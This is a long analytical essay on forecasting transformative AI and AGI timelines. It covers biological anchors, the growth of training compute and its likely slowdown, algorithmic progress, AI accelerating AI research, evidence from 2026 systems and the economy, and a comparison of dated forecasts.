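- The *lifetime* anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, this comes to 10^24 operations.
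- The *neural network* anchors estimate the cost of training a network about as powerful as a brain. The cost depends on how long the network must work on a task before it can learn whether it did well, which might be seconds, weeks or years.
- The *genome* anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The *evolution* anchor counts the computing in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary history, most of them in tiny worms. This comes to more than 10^40 operations.

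Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these anchors. According to Epoch AI, she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how fast spending would grow and chips and algorithms would improve, and got a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s.

Holden Karnofsky relied mainly on this work for his forecasts in the Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If the hazard rate is constant within each period, these figures imply an annual rate of about 0.7% until 2036, 2.4% from 2036 to 2060, and 1% from 2060 to 2100. The hazard rate in his forecast already peaked, but in the middle of the century instead of around 2030.

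Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which moved the date to 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander traces most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected better algorithms to make each operation about 1.3 times as effective every year, when the actual figure was about 3.

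Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best model of 2020, effective compute would reach that level in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one.

Cotra based her figure mainly on OpenAI's 44-fold saving in image recognition, then lowered it because a transformative task would be harder to optimize. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had questioned her figure in passing, but his main complaint was that the model relied on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model's forecast was overconfident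 because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach has appeared and that progress has mostly followed computing power, as Cotra expected. But he credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, which was that researchers would look for a better approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s.

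In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but defends the method as a way of setting limits on the date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he adds that this century will probably reach even some of the more extreme milestones in the biological anchors report. This supports a high chance of a transition by 2100, but whether the likelihood peaks around 2030 also depends on how fast training runs are growing and when that growth will slow.

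### How fast training runs are growing

Training compute is growing faster than it used to. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year between the Perceptron in 1957 and the LSTM in 1997, and by 0.7 a year between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-4 in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

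| Input | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 |

Spending on training has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar by about 1.49. Together they explain the growth in training compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which is about the same rate as between 1957 and 1997.

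Companies have also been training their models about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects companies to reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, so after that companies will need to add chips faster to keep up the present pace.

### When growth must slow

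Spending on computing cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, and that this spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029 and $41 trillion a year by late 2031, a third of what the world now produces annually.

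For a few years, the leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, to keep quadrupling their computing power each year, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had dramatically sped up economic growth.

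Long construction times may also slow the growth of computing. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five years. Investors also want to see returns before they pay for the next step. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's spending does not yet show this slowdown. The estimate assumed, based on that spending, that OpenAI's computing stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI now says that the spending is growing threefold a year.

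The size of the fall in growth is less certain than the fall itself. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculates that training runs may grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If funding then stops rising, growth drops to 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. A commenter expected growth of 1.56-fold a year instead, because chip factories would still be expanding. At that rate, the same increase would take 17 years.

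*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours that Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, reaches a similar figure from the supply of chips. Todd notes that AI already uses about half of the most advanced chip production. Once it uses nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML might be able to support only 20% more chips a year. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power grows by a little over 50% a year. Todd adds that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might overcome such limits, since the chipmaker TSMC has invested only $150 billion in five years.

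All these estimates put later growth at 0.15 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and they suggest that training runs could approach 10^30 operations before growth slows to that rate. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that chip production would allow runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations by the end of the decade. The premise that growth must slow is therefore the best supported of the three, provided AI itself doesn't transform the economy first.

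### Whether the requirement is an amount of compute

The weakest premise is that some amount of computing power would be enough to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that forecasters still assume, as Kurzweil did, a link between brain-scale computing power and AGI, but have not demonstrated it.

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, says the real obstacle is slow learning. Its example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft and learns over 2,500 times more slowly than a human. People can study how it plays and find ways to beat it before it adapts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that AI will not be able to do most jobs until it can keep learning as it works, which may require a breakthrough, not just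 larger training runs.

If transformative AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the chance of finding it in a given year depends on how many people are looking and how many experiments they can run. But those inputs cannot keep growing at their present rate either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would give it 300,000. So the yearly chance could still peak in these decades if discovery depends on a growing research effort. But there is no reason to expect a peak if one person might have the idea at any time, whatever the size of the field.

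Data could also run short before computing does. Nesov estimates that an efficient training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 1,400 trillion words or pieces of words, while a standard collection of web pages contains about 240 trillion. Todd thinks training models on problems with checkable answers largely solves this, because the correct solutions become new training data. This works well for mathematics and programming, but he acknowledges that it works less well for long projects with unclear goals, which make up much of most people's jobs.

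### Whether better methods outlast the spending

Better methods reduce the computing needed for transformative AI while training runs grow larger, so both bring it closer. Alexander puts annual growth at 3.6-fold for computing and threefold for efficiency, or about one order of magnitude combined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same total as a conservative estimate. At that rate, the simple calculation gives a chance of about 6.5% a year of reaching the required level. How far that chance falls after growth in computing slows depends on what happens to efficiency.

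| After computing growth slows to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year | Combined speed | Yearly chance (speed ÷ 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps growing threefold a year | 0.63 | 3.9% |
| Efficiency growth slows in the same proportion | 0.28 | 1.7% |

Researchers disagree even about how fast efficiency is improving now. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. For training efficiency, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

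Some evidence suggests that these gains depend on growth in computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 operations the gain might be only 20-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas could therefore come from one old idea that helped more as training runs grew. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the main result is an extrapolation to 10^23.

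*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. Under OpenAI's spending projections, growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this slowdown delays 50% reliability on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 in the model, and 80% reliability by seven years.

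The strongest evidence against such a close link comes from Epoch AI, which notes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute. It thinks better training data is a likelier explanation than scale. Companies could keep improving data after training runs stop growing quickly. The yearly chance could therefore fall by a factor of four, but it could also fall by less than half.

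### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over much of AI research, the hazard rate could rise even while computing grows slowly. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli finds that this requires two things to improve fast enough.

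Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If capability grows too slowly, people become the bottleneck. Efficiency is the amount of research that each chip produces on those tasks. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, a company only spreads the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli measures each by its return on research effort. A return above 1 means that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles what that research makes possible, so progress speeds up. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

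0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of past research thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to sustain progress. The return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1. When he varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, and its growth rate was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

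The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new systems. Forethought thinks there is a good chance that limits on computing would not prevent an explosion. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, expects these limits to be strong and leans towards thinking progress would not accelerate wildly. He reasons that if so many past gains came from larger training runs, researchers with a fixed number of chips may achieve much less than one would expect from the record.

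### Whether the chance peaks around 2030

Todd is the main proponent of the view that the yearly chance of reaching AGI will peak around 2030, rather than staying about the same over the next several five-year periods, as is commonly assumed. If AI cannot contribute enough to its own research by some point between 2028 and 2032, he expects that chance to fall substantially, because computing and the research workforce will both be growing more slowly. Nesov also thinks AGI could then take decades.

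Todd assigns a 40% chance to transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path before 2036, and 30% to everything else, though he says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If "the next few years" means until the end of 2029, they imply a hazard rate of about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035, so the rate declines only gently at first.

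Others dispute the timing or the size of the fall. Josh You of Epoch AI expects computing growth to slow unless the economy changes, but sees no reason for progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, since companies can still improve their chips and train new models. A commenter on Nesov's post thought that even if computing growth slowed by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to make full use of what they have. Ege Erdil disagrees more fundamentally, having argued for timelines of several decades. If most of the necessary work lies beyond 2030, the transition need not be most likely in the years when computing grows fastest.

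Uncertainty about AI research could also move the peak. Suppose there is an even chance that AI can sustain its own progress after growth in computing slows in 2031. The hazard rate is 20% a year if it can and 1.5% if it cannot. Someone who doesn't know which is true should estimate a chance of about 11% for the first year, up from 6.5% just before the slowdown. After ten years without a transition, they should be almost 90% sure that AI cannot sustain its own progress, and their estimate should have fallen to 3.6% a year. The peak would then come after the slowdown, and the chance would fall mainly because the transition had not happened.

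## What the AI systems of 2026 add

Davidson deliberately left AI systems' capabilities out of his prior, and the typicality argument doesn't use them either. A forecaster in late 2026 can take this evidence into account, much as the commuter with a prior for the 8:15 can check the departure board. How far the forecaster should update depends on how much better one view predicted the evidence than the other did.

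If this era is special, AI should by now be speeding up its own development and doing work that people recently thought was decades away. If AI is an ordinary technology, even a very important one, its effects should spread gradually, as those of electricity and computers did, and its mistakes should keep limiting its use.

### AI in AI research

AI companies use their own products as soon as they work, so signs of a transition should appear inside those companies first. OpenAI tracks how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, finish the jobs its researchers give them, and it published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four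 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely with the type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are jobs that researchers wanted done, which makes them better evidence than test questions. But researchers choose which jobs to give agents, so the figures understate progress if researchers assign harder jobs as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which jobs suit agents. OpenAI warns that the rise may partly reflect such changes in what researchers assign.

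The figures are also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. In September, an earlier report in the series, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the agents' total working time at 3.1 days for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding can raise a researcher's output only so far if the rest of her job is a strict bottleneck. If she used to spend half of her time on other things, even instant coding would at most double her output.

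*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue against forecasts of a fast takeoff. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asks how long a task can be before agents fall below 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the 80% threshold. If nobody could do 15% of the jobs researchers hand over, because the instructions leave something out or the idea is a bad one, agents must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks are one of the objections Naam discusses, and they could explain much of the gap. Still, a forecaster relying on benchmarks alone would have expected agents to work unsupervised for days, and they don't.

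### Choosing experiments

Agents that only write code would leave people to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make that decision, separately from how well they code. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote all the code. The test had eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

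Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing, though the 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. This measure of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in this way; it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that progress on these problems slows as the work goes on. If an expert needs the last 20 of her 40 hours for a small final improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach her score in half the time. A small gain in quality then looks like a doubling in efficiency. The three-month figure is accurate for the time saved, but it doesn't measure how fast the models' ideas are improving.

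Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' chosen solutions. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this does not set the models apart from good researchers working to a deadline. Access to the scoring method matters more, because the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half when the researchers hid that method on four of the problems. Real research rarely comes with a score, and the test does not cover choosing which problem to work on.

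### Whether progress is speeding up

If AI is speeding up its own development, overall progress should be getting faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year.

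The line has been straight since that change. We would expect a good new method to produce one jump followed by steady progress, and technologies of every kind have had such methods. Self-acceleration should bend the line upward repeatedly. However, a point on the index does not always represent the same gain in skill. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, efficiency at choosing experiments doubled with every 15.7 points before December 2025 and with every 4.6 points afterwards, so research skills could be improving faster and faster even though the line is straight.

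The best evidence of a second bend comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that a small team spent with the company's internal data, and on interviews with about fifteen of its staff. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% range as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

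*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the change, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress about two-thirds faster. In a simple feedback model where each gain leads to another r times as large, the total effect is 1/(1 − r) times the first gain, and an increase of two-thirds corresponds to an r of 0.4. This very loose comparison suggests that the feedback is real but well below the r of 1 needed for an explosion.

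Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once without changing pace. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, thinks the company has already reached that point (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), though she had not seen the redacted evidence either.

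### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

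This is a single event, with no control group and no count of the other problems on which Claude may have failed. But readers can accept the result without trusting a company's measurements. Davidson estimated that mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 famous conjectures a year. At that rate, they had a 0.6% chance of settling this one, which had been open for 167 years, in 2026 without AI.

It is less clear what the proof shows about other work. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until near the end, when, by his account, he could no longer keep up with Claude. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can determine for certain whether an argument is correct, a check that hardly any other profession has, and a system can try and discard as many arguments as its owner will pay for.

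Chess shows that a machine can master a hard intellectual task without being generally intelligent. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. The comparison with Claude is imperfect, because Claude also writes software and answers medical questions, and nobody built it to do number theory. A general system that proves the Riemann hypothesis is much more surprising on the ordinary view than a chess machine was.

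### Mistakes on easy questions

The same kinds of models still get simple things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average success rate fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

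This kind of unreliability would explain why companies adopt AI slowly. If each step of a job succeeds 98% of the time and nobody catches the errors, a fifty-step job comes out right only 36% of the time. Such unreliability also fits OpenAI's finding that people still had to step in during most of the longer tasks.

But the exam is poor evidence that AI is less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some model got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. Even after that selection, individual people answered the original question in each group correctly only 90.8% of the time. If people's mistakes are independent, someone that accurate would get four questions in a row right 68% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all sixteen answers right for 92.4% of the groups.

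People did worst on logic, which the models hardly ever got wrong. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading an image, and longer reasoning barely helped with those. When one of Google's models reasoned less, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics but only 3 on vision. Longer reasoning, which is behind much of the progress since 2024, may therefore do little for the many jobs that depend on looking at things.

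### The normal-technology view and the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganizing work around them. They argue that better models directly speed up only the invention of methods. The other stages depend on training, law, liability and habit, which change only as fast as people can adapt.

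Electricity is their model case. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

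Employment so far looks more like this than like a transition. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to their pay records up to 2024, and ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 1%. That study predates capable agents, and research at Stanford has found that employment of young Americans in the most exposed jobs has fallen relative to that of their peers. The loss of entry-level work in some occupations is serious, but past technologies have caused the same thing.

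The growth figures show no sign of a transition. The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, much as it did before chatbots appeared, while a transition as Cotra defines it would mean growth of 20 to 30% a year. A small rise would be hard to interpret now, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI it runs is useful.

The companies that sell AI are growing far faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of the leading ones, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's own growth does.

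Such growth can stay invisible in national statistics until late, as Hal Finney argued in 1998 about computers. Suppose AI's contribution equals 0.1% of world output this year and quadruples annually. It would add 0.3 percentage points to growth next year, 1.2 the year after and 4.8 the year after that. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against a transition already well advanced, but hardly any evidence against one that arrives in the 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think slow adoption will prevent AI's contribution from quadrupling every year.

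Their argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves, where adoption takes weeks. To explain why AI research will not take off there, they have to point to other obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. So they disagree mainly about how close that system is.

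### How strong the evidence has to be

One person might give a prior of 1% to the claim that the transition will come by 2040, perhaps because such changes are rare in history, while another gives it 20%. Their prior odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, so by Bayes' rule the first person needs evidence with a Bayes factor above 99 to raise the probability above one half, and the second needs a factor above 4.

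The following likelihoods are only illustrative:

| Observation by the end of 2026 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clearly speeds up AI research | 80% | 25% | 3.2 |
| AI proves something like the Riemann hypothesis | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Economic growth has not accelerated | 85% | 99% | 0.86 |

If the three observations are independent, the combined factor is 9.6. The person who started at 20% should now be at 71%, and the person who started at 1% should be at 9%. But the first two are not independent, because models that are good at problems with checkable answers will do well at both programming and proofs. If the proof adds a factor of only 1.5 once we know about the research, the combined factor is 4.1, and the two people end up at 51% and 4%.

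On numbers like these, the evidence of 2026 matters a great deal, but the prior still matters. Someone who thinks a prior of 1% was reasonable can consistently remain doubtful after seeing everything above. Changing that person's mind would take something with less than a 1% chance of happening if the ordinary view were true, and neither a doubling of one company's pace nor a famous proof is quite that unlikely.

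### What would tell them apart

Several possible observations would be much less ambiguous.

| What to watch | A large but ordinary technology | A transition |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress when chips and staff stop growing | Slows | Keeps rising |
| Who sets research priorities in AI companies | People | Mostly AI, with results at least as good |
| Long jobs with unclear goals | Need frequent human correction | AI finishes them unaided |
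| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Change tasks | Companies stop needing them, while output rises |
| Growth in the richest economies | At most a point or two faster for a decade | Far outside anything since 1900 |

The last row needs a high threshold because American productivity growth rose by more than a percentage point from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, largely because of computers, and then fell back. A repeat of that would not settle the question. Growth of 6 or 7% for several years in an already rich country would be much stronger evidence.

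The first row should give the earliest answer, since it requires no change in the wider economy. It is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because the necessary figures are mostly secret and the public tests are becoming less informative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

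## What dated forecasts say and how far to trust them

Anyone who puts a date on AGI has to combine a prior with evidence like this, and most forecasters do it by judgment. Their dates for a 50% chance of AGI now range from about 2029 to the late 2050s, partly because they define AGI differently.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. The survey asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them that way. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 survey with results "coming soon", but in 2026 the RAND review *Artificial General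 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relied on the 2023 figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts, from April and May. The paper defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

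The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that AGI does arrive this century, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by about 2057.

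Forecasts on the website Metaculus, where anyone can take part, are much earlier. As of February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts there averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The definition of AGI includes robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, so a system could automate most office work and still not qualify. It doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so meeting it wouldn't necessarily mean that a system could do most remote jobs.

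The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its members' personal forecasts. The first milestone they forecast is an *automated coder*, an AI system good enough at writing software that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also became about a year and a half earlier, moving to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

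A later update moved their forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasters now explicitly assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Someone who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates.

In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues for keeping a very wide range of dates. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and able to take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

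| Forecast | Event | Even odds by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | about 2057 | 20% by 2039, 80% by 2100 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI passes four tests, including robotics | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
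| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2029 | 10% by 2027 and 10% after 2050, before the April change |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | about mid-2033 | |
| Ord, 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 10% by 2029, 10% after about 2125 |

AI companies have also named dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that it may fail, according to The Gentle Light. The company said in September that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". Such targets help show what a company is planning for, but they do not include probabilities, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its targets.

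Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a wider range in early 2025, saying AI might be like a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

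The AI Futures Project describes a simple version of its method in the later update. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. At that rate, going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

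The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on the current speed-up from AI and how fast it grows. Based on a study by METR, Kokotajlo regards 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up. That 4% gain would have to double almost nine times to reach the automated coder, which would take 44 months. Staff at Anthropic put their own speed-up at about four times, and the update calculates from their answers that the gain might double every three and a half months. With those figures, the automated coder would be nine months away.

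The group also made forecasts from METR's measurements of task length and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### A peak or a long tail

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures divide the experts' 80% into four equal parts, so the experts give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each period.

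| Period | Chance of AGI in the period | Average chance per decade | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 6% | 2.0% |

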